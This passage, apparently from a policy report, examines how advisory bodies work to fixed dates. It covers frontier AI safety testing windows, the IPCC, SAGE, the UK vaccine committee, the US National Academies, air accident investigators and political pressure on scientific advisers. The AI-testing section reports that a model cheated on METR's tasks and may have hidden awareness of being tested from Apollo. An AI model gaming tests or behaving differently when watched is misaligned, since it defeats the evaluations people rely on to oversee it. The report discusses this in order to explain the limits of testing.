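| 150 | 5% | about 2% |
| 300 | 0.2% | about 1% |

The time available for testing limits the number of runs. Suppose each run takes six hours and the testers can keep five going at once, day and night, for a total of 20 runs a day. If they have three days and spend the first getting the model to work, they can do 40 runs. If none of these is dangerous, they can say that the true rate of dangerous runs on that task is unlikely to be above 7.5 per cent. With four weeks they could do 540 runs, and the same result would lower the limit to about 0.6 per cent, which still allows for 6,000 dangerous runs in every million.

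If the testers divide their 40 runs equally among four dangers, they have only ten for each, and the upper limit for each danger is about 26 per cent (the 3/n shortcut is too rough for so few runs). At the rate of the British institute's July 2026 incident (10 of 122 runs), a tester who stopped after ten runs would have had a 43 per cent chance of missing the problem.

These limits are also best-case figures, because they assume that the runs are independent, the tasks resemble what users will ask for, the testers recognise dangerous behaviour, and the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

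More computing power can solve the problem of numbers, because testers could run hundreds of copies at once. It helps less with inventing a good test or working out why a model behaved oddly, which take people and time.

### How long outside testers get

The companies' safety documents, called system cards, and the testers' reports sometimes state how long the outside testing lasted. The blogger miclchen used an AI model to collect these figures for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* and checked some by hand. The list includes only tests whose length was disclosed, so they may not be typical.

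| Model and release date | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | about a week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AI Security Institute | less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
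| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AI Security Institute | three working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The two figures for o3 and o4-mini come from OpenAI and METR and describe the same work. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks. Only GPT-5 came close, since METR first received a version four weeks before release. The American government's voluntary framework provides for access up to 30 days before release, which could allow about as long as the European code.

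Some testers get no time with a model before its release. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving the British institute early access, according to a *Financial Times* report covered in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days earlier.

Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest case of a deadline preventing a finding. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, received a first version on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. It expected that developing the right experiments would take significant time, and it declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on schedule on 5 February without that assessment. Declining was better than giving a vague reassurance, because readers of the system card could see that the question was still open.

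Extra time would not settle every question. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, counting length by how long the task takes a person. The model cheated on many of the tasks, and the answer depended on how METR scored the cheating:

- 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure
- 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, with a range from 13 to 11,400
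- more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success

METR did not treat any of the three as a reliable measurement. Another month of running the same tasks would not have shown which scoring was right. METR was also running out of tasks that were hard enough. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reported that only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more. METR could write harder tasks, but probably not in the week or two before a release.

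Apollo had a different difficulty with the same model. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, statements about being tested appeared far less often in GPT-5.6 Sol's output than in GPT-5.5's. The model may have detected the tests less often, or it may have detected them without mentioning it. In the second case, even many clean runs would be poor evidence of how it behaves outside tests.

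One way to reduce the pressure is to separate testing from the release date. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Over a month not tied to any product launch, METR assessed the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. Such an assessment does not delay a release, so the companies have less reason to cut it short. But a model released later may differ from the one tested.

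Britain's institute tests models both before and after deployment, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Later tests can lower the upper limit on how dangerous a model might be, but by then people are already using the model, and if its weights are public, nobody can recall it.

### When is it worth waiting?

A minister deciding whether to wait for more evidence can compare the cost of the delay with what the extra time is likely to prevent. Waiting pays if:

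(chance of error now − chance of error later) × cost of an error > cost of delay

Suppose a minister must decide whether to let hospitals use an AI system. Her scientific advisers think there is a 20 per cent chance that a decision today would be wrong, and that another month of testing would reduce this to 12 per cent. If a wrong decision would cost £500 million, the month of testing is worth 8 per cent of that, or £40 million. The minister should wait if the delay would cost less than £40 million and decide now if it would cost more, even though her advisers would know more in a month.

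By the same calculation, a delay that costs £30 million must reduce the chance of error by at least 6 percentage points to be worthwhile, and one that costs £50 million must reduce it by at least 10. Advisers are unlikely to know that the reduction would be exactly 8 points, but they may be able to say whether it would be more than 6, which is much easier to judge by Friday.

Each extension needs its own calculation. If a second month would reduce the chance of error only from 12 to 10 per cent, it is worth £10 million, and the minister would be wrong to wait for it even though the first delay was justified. Extra evidence is also worth nothing if it could not change the decision. If the government would approve the system whatever the tests found, another month of testing would not reduce the chance of a wrong decision.

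The cost of the December rush is hard to measure. Cohen and colleagues estimated it by multiplying 77 drugs a year in the United States and the European Union by about 1,200 adverse-effect reports per drug and by the 20 per cent excess, which gives about 18,500 extra reports. In American data, 7.6 per cent of reports involved a death, which implies about 1,400 deaths a year. They valued each life at $885,000, a low official figure, and put the loss at $1.2 billion. Under other assumptions, the estimate rose to 9,000 deaths and $8 billion.

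That covers only the harm from errors. The authors could not measure how much patients gained from getting the drugs sooner, and they accept that faster approval might do more good than harm if regulators are usually too cautious. But excessive caution would be a reason to relax the standard all year, not just in the last ten days of December. They suggest, among other things, holding back drugs approved in a rush and reviewing them again in January. For most drugs, patients would wait a few weeks longer, so even a modest fall in harm might justify the delay.

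Ministers and officials also have a reason to undervalue delay. A missed deadline is public at once and they can be blamed for it, while the harm from a hasty decision is uncertain and may appear only after they have left office. Suppose the minister in the example gives the future error only half its true weight. The month of testing then seems worth £20 million instead of £40 million, so the minister refuses a delay that costs £30 million, even though the public would have been better off with it.

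## How do other advisory bodies meet a fixed date?

Older advisory bodies usually meet fixed dates by promising ministers less than they would like to know. Some stage their output, publishing facts early and explanations later. Others state how confident they are in each finding, narrow the question, call on experts who already work together, or decline to reach a conclusion. These techniques protect the findings but leave part of the decision to somebody else, and things have gone wrong when nobody was ready to take it on. The climate panel has a different problem, because the governments that set its dates disagree about whether its findings should arrive in time.

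| Body | Who sets the date | What it delivers | What it leaves to later work or to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate panel (IPCC) | Its member governments | A full report and a summary that governments approve | Recommendations, and gaps that later reports can fill |
| Britain's emergency science group (SAGE) | Ministers' meetings and the emergency itself | Short consensus statements, often within days | Weighing health against other costs |
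| Britain's vaccine committee (JCVI), 2021 | Ministers, with the school term in view | A judgement on the medical benefit to children | The effects on schooling |
| US National Academies, 2025 | A regulator's consultation deadline | A review of the evidence of harm | Whether and how to regulate |
| Air accident investigators | An international convention | The known facts, within 30 days | The causes |

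### The IPCC's division of labour

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has 195 member governments and assesses published research instead of doing its own. Under its procedures (IPCC, 2018), governments decide whether to have a report, then agree its outline, schedule and budget. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, but the panel's elected scientific leaders choose the authors, who write the chapters and decide how to handle reviewers' comments.

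The rules protect some of the scientists' time. Expert reviewers normally get eight weeks with a draft and never less than six, and governments get at least eight, unless the panel decides otherwise. Authors must also express their confidence in a fixed vocabulary, based on the strength of the evidence and how far the research agrees. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent, and "very likely" at least 90. An author short of time or evidence can state lower confidence and still meet the deadline.

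Drafts are confidential until governments accept the report. The panel then publishes them with every review comment and the authors' replies, so an outsider can see who asked for a change and why the authors made it.

The last step is line-by-line approval of the summary for policymakers, with its authors present. According to the IPCC (2024), their presence ensures that any change to the summary is sound and consistent with the underlying chapters. The full report gets a lighter endorsement, called acceptance, without line-by-line discussion. Even after acceptance, authors may change a chapter to make it consistent with the approved summary, but they have to list such changes in writing.

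### What approval does to the text

Governments find it harder to disown a sentence once they have argued over it. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* describes this as a sense of ownership, and treats governments' endorsement as key to the panel's perceived success. But the process also makes the text longer and gives governments a chance to slant it.

*How IPCC Science-Policy Interactions Shape Its Policymaker Summaries*, an analysis of the revisions, found that review and approval lengthened recent summaries by between 17 and 53 per cent. Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* reported that the four researchers, from the Carnegie Institution for Science, also found the approved versions were often clearer than the first drafts. A clearer sentence can still say less than the original, however. One of the four, Chris Field, called the process "a little jewel", but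 he had co-chaired the group that produced one such summary, so he is hardly a detached judge.

Bias is harder to detect, and the best evidence of it comes from an earlier stage, when governments send written comments on the draft. Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, examined the comments on the 2022 summary about cutting emissions. Authors were more likely to accept a comment from the government of the country where they worked. This held for both additions and deletions, and the changes affected substance as well as style.

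Crippa and Bayer doubt that governments pressure IPCC authors directly, because authors who worked for a government did not seem to favour that government's comments. They attribute governments' influence to career incentives, since governments fund research and fill prestigious posts. In their survey, 26 per cent of authors listed the hope of a future academic or political appointment among their reasons for joining the IPCC.

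The finding is a correlation and may not reflect favouritism. A government may get its comments from national experts who know the authors' field, which could make its comments better on those sections. Crippa and Bayer also ran an experiment that randomly varied the nationality of the government behind a comment, and they found no favouritism. They argue that the experiment made each choice traceable to one person, whereas real authors decide in teams and can point to the full report as their reason. That may be right, but the experiment was the only direct test of their claim. If their explanation is right, recording which author accepted each comment would be a simple remedy.

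### The report on 1.5 degrees

The IPCC's 2018 report on global warming of 1.5°C shows that a deadline set by governments can prompt research that would not otherwise be done. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015, they promised to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C. They knew little about what that would take or how much harm it would avoid compared with 2°C, and they invited the IPCC to report on this by 2018. The scientists writing the report feared they would have few studies to assess, but a surprising number of researchers responded to the request, according to the *Summary report, 1–6 October 2018* (2018) by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports from inside UN environmental meetings.

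The authors finished the report 18 months after they first met. In that time, 91 authors and review editors cited more than 6,000 references and received 42,001 review comments, an average of about 77 a day (IPCC, 2018).

The approval session in Incheon, South Korea, began on 1 October 2018. Several delegations complained at the start that they had received the final draft only the day before, after spending their time on the June version. For each part of the summary, a co-chair presented the headline statement, and delegates worked through the paragraphs below it before returning to the headline. Smaller groups handled difficult passages.

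The authors declined to add claims that they lacked the evidence to support. Four countries wanted a mention of drought in a paragraph on how half a degree of warming had already affected extreme weather. An author told them that the report had not assessed drought at that amount of warming because there was too little research. Ukraine wanted the text on rapid polar warming to cover parts of Antarctica, and the authors replied that they had broad evidence for the Arctic but not for the Antarctic. Both requests were for a stronger warning, which shows that pressure on a scientific text is not always meant to weaken it.

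Other requests were about emphasis. Germany and other European countries wanted the summary to describe the steep decline of coal, while the United States wanted it to include the shares of nuclear power and of fossil fuels with carbon capture. Saudi Arabia and others asked for the difference in cost between the two limits to be given as a marginal cost (the cost of the last and most expensive tonne of emissions avoided), which made the stricter limit look expensive. Any of these figures could be accurate, but each would have given readers a different impression.

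The longest dispute was over whether the summary should mention the Paris Agreement. It lasted through Friday night, until the co-chairs invoked the rules for when consensus fails, and the meeting's report recorded reservations from Saudi Arabia and Egypt. The session ended 22 hours late (Bose, 2018, *New IPCC report on global warming of 1.5°C adopted*). The United States stated that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings. A government can therefore record its objection without blocking the others. The summary still came out two months before the climate conference where it was due.

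The Earth Negotiations Bulletin judged that some of the summary "may have lost poignancy" but that its urgent message survived. The published findings support that. For example, carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall by about 45 per cent between 2010 and 2030 to keep warming to 1.5°C, and more than 99 per cent of coral reefs would be lost at 2°C, compared with 70 to 90 per cent at 1.5°C.

The short timetable left important gaps, for example on how much carbon the land and oceans absorb. The IPCC already had two more reports due in 2019, one on land and one on the oceans and ice, so those reports could take up much of what it could not settle by October 2018. The UN panel on AI similarly promised further work when it called its first report preliminary.

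### The seventh assessment and the 2028 review

The IPCC's current dispute is about the date itself. The Paris Agreement requires a global stocktake every five years, a formal review of countries' progress on climate change that guides their next pledges. The second is due to finish at a UN climate summit in late 2028. Governments asked the IPCC in 2023 to have its next reports ready in time (Climate Analytics, 2024), but they could not agree on a schedule in six consecutive meetings from 2024 to October 2026.

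An IPCC assessment takes about seven years, but the stocktake happens every five. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026), an account for the advocacy group Third World Network, describes three remedies that the panel had considered since 2017: shortening its cycle to five years, lengthening it to ten with an update in the middle, or keeping the seven years and writing short special reports for each stocktake. The task group on the question ended in deadlock. According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC*, governments had another chance to replace the huge assessment with a series of shorter reports in Istanbul, at the first meeting of the present dispute, but chose the usual assessment. Publishing in stages would have removed much of the conflict, because a short report on the stocktake's main questions need not wait for three complete volumes.

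At the October 2026 meeting in Addis Ababa, delegates got as far as four possible timetables for the three volumes.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Under all four options, the physical science volume would come out before the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028, but the other two would not. The dispute is over whether those two, on the damage from climate change and the means of limiting it, will be out before ministers draw their conclusions at the summit. Under option 3, they would be published nine and ten months later than under option 1. That delay is modest for a scientific report, but it would put the findings after the summit, and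 the next stocktake is five years after that.

Many rich countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want all three volumes in 2028. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted that date, according to *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026). They argue that a longer schedule would protect the quality of the science and give developing countries a fair chance to take part. India told the Addis Ababa meeting that the IPCC's work goes beyond serving one review of climate policy.

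Their case has some merit. The panel chose its authors only in August 2025, so even the slower of the two options that finish in 2028 gives them little more than three years to write three volumes, and overlapping reviews are hardest on governments with few scientists. But the poorest countries and the small islands have the fewest scientists, and they are among those asking for the earlier date. Some of the countries resisting it also depend on selling oil and gas, and would have reason to prefer a stocktake without a new assessment of how to cut emissions. Their argument about participation may still be right, but the dispute shows that a government can keep a finding out of a decision without challenging the finding itself.

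The negotiations themselves have excluded delegations that both sides say they want to protect. Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China* reported that the 2025 session in Hangzhou overran by more than 30 hours. Many delegates from small islands and the least developed countries had to leave before the final decisions.

By late 2026 the dispute had spread to the budget. The Addis Ababa meeting ended without one, and Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the session described a "serious funding crisis". Governments met again online in the first days of December. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that early on 4 December they agreed a budget for 2027, which kept the work from stopping at the end of the month, and deferred the timetable to a March meeting in Singapore. The IPCC announced that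 all its planned work could continue. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called the announcement "optimistic" and even "misleading", because the work would continue under very difficult conditions.

The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, said in April that the reports could be out by the end of 2028 only if governments settled the schedule before the end of 2026. By that test, governments have missed their chance to meet the 2028 date. Skea's deadline may have some slack in it, and authors can keep drafting while governments argue. But each month without a schedule makes the slower options more likely, so countries that want delay can get much of it by not agreeing.

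### SAGE and the pandemic

Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) had only days to prepare its advice, while the IPCC has years. The government convenes SAGE for a particular crisis, and during the Covid-19 pandemic the government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, and England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, chaired it together. SAGE had to deliver its advice in time for ministerial meetings, so the dates of those meetings set its deadlines.

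SAGE could work at this speed because many of its experts already belonged to standing groups. The health department had a committee of pandemic modellers before Covid-19 appeared. During the crisis, several university teams ran separate models of the epidemic, and the committee combined their results into one agreed range. If one team made a mistake, the others had a chance to catch it before ministers saw the result. SAGE then recorded its consensus in a few pages of minutes, often noting how confident its members were.

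SAGE made a serious error in March 2020 even though it stated its uncertainty. It wrote in its minutes for 16 March that British cases "may" be doubling every five or six days. A week later, it estimated that the number of patients in intensive care was doubling every three to four days. Over two weeks, an epidemic that doubles every five and a half days grows about sixfold, while one that doubles every three and a half days grows sixteenfold. SAGE did advise ministers on 16 March to bring in more social distancing as soon as possible. Advisers who warn that an estimate is uncertain help most when they also explain which direction of error would do more harm.

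SAGE's advice reached the public later than it reached ministers. The government published no minutes until the end of May 2020, more than four months after the group's first meeting on the virus and two months after the first lockdown began. Outside scientists could not check the reasoning while it still affected decisions, and when ministers said they were following the science, the public could not compare their decisions with SAGE's advice.

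In a second, more awkward case that autumn, SAGE met on 21 September and put a "circuit-breaker", a short lockdown to bring infections down, at the top of a list of measures to consider urgently. Ministers chose milder restrictions. The minutes came out three weeks after the meeting, on 12 October, hours after the prime minister, Boris Johnson, had announced a new system of local tiers. England went into a second lockdown on 5 November.

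Ministers were entitled to reject the advice, since a lockdown does harm that SAGE was not equipped to weigh. The three-week gap matters because Parliament and the public could have used that time to ask why ministers had rejected the advice.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry reported on these decisions in November 2025. It described the government's response as "too little, too late" and February 2020 as a lost month. It found that SAGE had given high-quality advice at extreme speed, but that the government had limited the value of that advice by not making its aims clear to the scientists. Advisers can't say which measures would be enough unless they know whether ministers want to suppress an epidemic or only slow it.

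The inquiry's criticism of the delay extended beyond ministers. It found no basis in behavioural science for "behavioural fatigue", the idea that people would soon tire of restrictions, which was used in March as a reason not to start them too early. It also cited modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. That estimate is less certain than the criticism it supports, because it depends on how much people would have changed their behaviour without an order. But it gives a rough idea of how many deaths a week's delay can cause when cases are doubling every few days. In those conditions, a quick, uncertain answer is usually more useful than a careful one a week later.

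### The vaccine committee's narrow question

The Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI), a standing committee of medical experts, advises British ministers on who should be offered a vaccine. In the summer of 2021, ministers wanted to know whether to offer Covid-19 vaccines to healthy children aged 12 to 15. Britain's medicines regulator had approved the Pfizer vaccine for that age group in June, and schools were about to reopen after the holidays.

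On 3 September the committee gave an answer deliberately limited to health. It found that vaccination would probably do these children slightly more good than harm. Few of them became seriously ill with Covid-19, and the vaccine carried a very small risk of heart inflammation whose long-term effects were unknown. It concluded that the margin was too small to justify offering the vaccine to every healthy child. It said it was not the right body to judge the effects on education and suggested that ministers consult the chief medical officers.

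Ministers did so. The chief medical officers of the four UK nations accepted the committee's medical finding but also considered the harm to children when outbreaks disrupted their schooling. On 13 September they recommended one dose for everyone in the age group, and ministers agreed.

To many parents this looked like one set of experts overruling another, or like a government asking again until it heard the answer it wanted. The second suspicion is reasonable in general, because a minister who can choose a new adviser after every unwelcome answer will eventually find a willing one. It is less plausible here because the committee had proposed the second question itself, the chief medical officers did not dispute its answer to the first, and both sets of reasons were public. Readers could see that the medical benefit was small and that the effect on schooling had decided the matter, which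 would have been much harder to see if the committee had combined the two in one recommendation.

Ministers should have asked both questions in June, though, when the effect on schools was an obvious consideration. They asked the wider one only after getting the narrow answer, so the advice on schooling arrived after term had started.

### The National Academies in six weeks

The US National Academies normally work slowly because their procedures are meant to protect independence. A study's sponsor, often a federal agency, agrees on the question in advance. The Academies then choose a committee, publish the proposed names for comment and check for conflicts of interest. The committee deliberates in private, and anonymous outside experts review its draft. The sponsor cannot ask for changes to the text. The process commonly takes more than a year, and the 1983 committee on risk assessment took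 fifteen months.

In 2025 the National Academies completed a study in about six weeks. At the end of July, the Environmental Protection Agency had proposed withdrawing its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the legal basis for much American climate regulation. It cited, among other things, a new climate report from the Department of Energy. The public had until 22 September to comment. The Academies announced a fast-track review of the evidence on 7 August and published it on 17 September. The committee, led by the biologist Shirley Tilghman, concluded that the 2009 finding had been accurate and that the evidence for it had since grown stronger.

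The committee saved time by narrowing the question to whether emissions harm Americans' health and welfare, and by concentrating on research since 2009. It made no recommendation about the regulation, and it kept the outside review. It could also draw on decades of earlier assessments, including the IPCC's, so the example is weak evidence of how fast the Academies could judge something new. A committee asked whether a recently discovered chemical was dangerous would have had no such literature.

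No agency had asked for the review, and the Academies paid for it themselves. This freed them from any sponsor's timetable, but it also exposed them to the accusation that they were provoking a dispute. James Comer, the Republican who chaired the House of Representatives' oversight committee, opened an inquiry into the study and called it partisan before it was finished, when he could not have read its conclusions. The Academies certainly chose the date deliberately, since a review published in October would have missed the consultation. But timing a review so that it can inform a decision is different from selecting which evidence it includes.

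### Air accident investigators

Air accident investigators have the simplest arrangement. Under an annex to the international convention on civil aviation, the country leading an investigation into a crash involving any but the smallest aircraft must send out a preliminary report within 30 days. The final report should follow within a year if possible. If it takes longer, investigators issue a statement on each anniversary of the crash reporting their progress. Their only purpose is to prevent further accidents, and under the convention they are not to assign blame.

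The preliminary report contains what investigators have established so far about the flight's history, the state of the wreckage, and the weather, along with early data from the recorders. It normally does not say why the aircraft crashed. People in aviation don't regard this as evasion because they know that the causes belong in the final report, and this expectation makes it much easier for the investigating body to withhold a conclusion.

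Investigators can act to protect passengers before they know what caused a crash, because they can issue an urgent safety recommendation at any stage. If they find a cracked part in the first week, they can tell airlines to inspect the same part on other aircraft without having proved that the crack caused the crash. A precaution requires less proof than a finding of cause, and the two can have separate deadlines.

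Early facts can still mislead. An Air India Boeing 787 crashed after take-off from Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 260 people. India's investigators published their preliminary report a month later. It said that the two engines' fuel switches had moved to the cut-off position within about a second of each other. It also said that one pilot had asked the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other had replied that he had not. It did not identify which pilot said what, or explain how the switches came to move. Within days, news reports suggested that the captain had moved them on purpose, and the head of the American accident investigation board publicly called such reports premature.

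The investigators kept to the facts, but they paraphrased one cockpit exchange, which led readers to speculate without enough information to check their guesses. Publishing the full transcript at that stage might have been worse. Leaving the exchange out would have avoided the speculation, but the investigators might later have been accused of concealing it.

A preliminary report can also be accurate but lead to too little action. In November 2018, 30 days after a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, Indonesian investigators reported that an automatic system had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down while the crew tried to raise it. Boeing and the American regulator had already sent pilots instructions on how to respond, and airlines kept flying the model. In March 2019, another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia after the same system activated, killing 157 people.

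The 30-day rule has an advantage over the IPCC's timetables because governments agreed to it as a general rule, before anyone knew which airline, manufacturer or country the next accident would embarrass. The IPCC's members negotiate a new timetable for each assessment, when every government can already guess which findings it would want delayed.

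## How do governments press advisers whose findings they dislike?

A government that dislikes a finding can dismiss the advisers responsible, order them to change it, or ask them to reword a draft. Dismissals are the most visible, but requests to reword drafts are far more common. About half the British academics in one survey had received at least one such request during their most recent government study. The same survey suggests that a ministry affects the conclusions most when it writes the research questions.

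### The drugs adviser who spoke out

Britain's home secretary must consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, a statutory body, before changing a drug's legal class. But the home secretary also appoints the council's members, so its legal status did not protect its chairman, the psychopharmacologist David Nutt, in 2009.

Nutt gave a lecture at King's College London in July of that year. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies had invited him and published an edited version of the lecture in late October, according to Garside's *Open letter to the Home Secretary*. Nutt said that smoking cannabis carried only a "relatively small risk" of psychotic illness, as Corbyn reported in *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary* (2009). He also considered cannabis, ecstasy and LSD less harmful than alcohol and tobacco. He criticised the government's recent decision to move cannabis back to a stricter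 class against the council's advice.

On 30 October the home secretary, Alan Johnson, told Nutt to resign. Johnson said he had "lost confidence" in Nutt's ability to give impartial advice (Laurance, 2009, *Sacked*). In an interview that weekend, he argued that a chief adviser cannot also campaign in public against the government's decisions (quoted in Smith, 2009).

Johnson's argument has some force. A minister and an adviser need to discuss unfinished policy in private, which is harder if the minister expects the adviser to attack it in public. Listeners may also assume a chairman speaks for the whole council. But the rule is hard to apply when a policy depends on a factual claim. If a government defends a strict law by saying that cannabis is very harmful, a chairman who reports that the harm is modest contradicts the policy just by doing his job. Nutt's lecture contained both findings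 about harm and criticism of a decision, and Johnson's objection to campaigning applies only to the criticism.

The blog post *Classifying drugs* (2009) objected more simply that Nutt was not a civil servant. He was a university professor who advised the government part-time, and he had never accepted a civil servant's limits on public comment. The staff of an in-house institute could not use that defence.

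Nutt continued to speak out after his dismissal, accusing the government of misleading the public. The dismissal also weakened the council. *Outrage over drug adviser's dismissal* (Corbyn, 2009) reported that two members had resigned within a week and that the other 28 were due to meet to decide whether to take further action. By February 2010, some of Britain's best-known scientists were in dispute with ministers over new rules for advisers, according to *Scientists protest against proposals on advisory group membership* (Dyer, 2010).

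### Replacing a whole committee

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, went much further in June 2025, when he dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices on the same day. The committee recommends to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) which vaccines Americans should have, and its advice helps determine which ones insurers and public programmes pay for.

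His department gave two main reasons in a statement (HHS, 2025). It said the public had lost trust in a committee that had become a "rubber stamp" for industry. It also complained that the Biden administration had appointed all 17 members, 13 of them in 2024, so the new administration could not have chosen a majority until 2028.

The first reason would justify removing any member with a serious conflict of interest, but the statement did not identify one. The second is openly political. Kennedy could change vaccine policy without a majority on the committee, because the CDC can reject its recommendations, but he needed one if he wanted the committee to endorse the changes.

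Kennedy appointed the first replacements two days after the dismissals. Over the next six months the new committee voted for three changes that medical groups later challenged:

- in June, that manufacturers should stop using the preservative thimerosal in flu vaccines
- in September, that Covid-19 vaccination should no longer be routine but a matter for patients and their doctors
- in December, by 8 votes to 3, that parents should decide individually about hepatitis B vaccine for babies whose mothers test negative for the virus

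The CDC adopted all three. The administration also made changes without asking the committee. In May 2025, before the dismissals, Kennedy had ordered the CDC to stop recommending Covid-19 vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women. In January 2026, the CDC cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11 after the president asked for a schedule closer to those of other countries.

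The American Academy of Pediatrics began publishing its own vaccine schedule in August 2025. The same day, Kennedy said the academy should warn doctors and hospitals that advice that differed from the CDC's list did not carry the same legal protection. A government that replaces its advisers may also discourage people from following outside advice.

The academy and other medical groups had already sued. On 16 March 2026, federal judge Brian Murphy found that they would probably win. In *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Murphy (2026) wrote that the government had appointed the new members without the "rigorous screening" it had used for decades. He thought the new committee probably broke the law requiring such bodies to be balanced. He suspended the January cuts, the three votes and the appointments of 13 members. His order was provisional and mainly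 about procedure, so it did not settle the scientific disputes over the vaccines.

The administration appealed only against the suspension of its appointees. In June its lawyers, Woodward and Zorn (2026), complained in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* that one judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, reports that some of the appeals judges seemed to have doubts about the order when they heard the case on 6 October. The chief judge, David Barron, said the order did not explain why blocking the appointees was legally justified.

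By then the committee had not met since Murphy's ruling. It had cancelled two meetings, and the government said the committee had too few members to issue recommendations on flu and other vaccines. The medical groups had won back many of the old recommendations but not a working committee, because a court cannot easily find new experts whom both sides will accept.

### The jobs figures

President Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, within hours of an unwelcome jobs report. On 1 August 2025 the bureau reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its May and June estimates by a combined 258,000, as Sharma (2025) noted in *Donald Trump Fires BLS Chief After Weak Jobs Report*. The White House's removal of the American AI centre's director in April 2026, by contrast, did not follow any published finding of his.

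Trump said the figures were "rigged" to make him and the Republicans look bad. He gave no evidence of manipulation, according to *Trump fires labor data chief over disappointing jobs report* (Camino Gonzalez, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *Trump Fires Labor Statistics Head, Prompting Concerns About Data* (2025) reported that economists who had served under both parties defended McEntarfer and the bureau.

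The revision was unusually large, reducing estimated job growth over the two months from 291,000 to 33,000, and it was reasonable to ask why. But the bureau always revises these figures, because it publishes a first estimate before all the employers in its survey have replied and corrects it as more answers arrive. This gives governments and businesses an early figure, but it also lets a politician present an ordinary correction as evidence of dishonesty.

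A commissioner would also find it hard to rig the figures alone. McEntarfer was the bureau's only political appointee, and career staff collect and analyse the data. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*, the bureau belongs to the Department of Labor but operates without direction from it. Although that arrangement protected the staff from the department, the president could still fire the commissioner.

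The firing had no obvious effect on the next figures. William Wiatrowski, a longtime bureau official, became acting head, according to Axios' *Trump fires labor statistics chief after weak jobs report* (2025). In September the bureau reported just 22,000 new jobs for August and revised its June figure to a small loss. The firing may do more harm to confidence in favorable figures, because readers of a strong jobs report now have to consider whether the staff would have dared to publish a weak one.

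### An institute under instruction

A ministry with authority over scientists can instruct them instead of dismissing them. Germany's Robert Koch Institute, which monitors infectious diseases, is an in-house institute of the health ministry. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the institute published an official risk level for the population. Courts often relied on it when ruling on challenges to the restrictions.

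According to the minutes of the institute's crisis team, the ministry intervened in the risk level at least once, when it rejected a reduction from "very high" to "high". Multipolar, an online magazine that opposed many of the restrictions, dated the entry to 25 February 2022. A Bundestag paper quotes the same entry but relies on press reports for the claim that the health minister, Karl Lauterbach, gave the order for political reasons.

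In March 2024, Lauterbach had said that the institute worked independently of political instruction, according to *RKI-Protokolle veröffentlicht*. He was answering a claim that outsiders had influenced the decision to raise the risk level in March 2020. Multipolar had by then published heavily redacted minutes from January 2020 to April 2021, a period before he became minister. The February 2022 entry comes from minutes that leaked later, and it concerns his own ministry. His description clearly does not fit the whole pandemic, though the entry does not prove that he was wrong about 2020.

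The evidence about 2020 is weaker. *Risikobewertung* (Schreyer, 2024), an article for Multipolar, reported that the government had admitted that the institute's specialist staff took no part in raising the risk level. The institute's president, Lothar Wieler, and his deputy, Lars Schaade, made the decision. This does not show that a minister told them what to decide.

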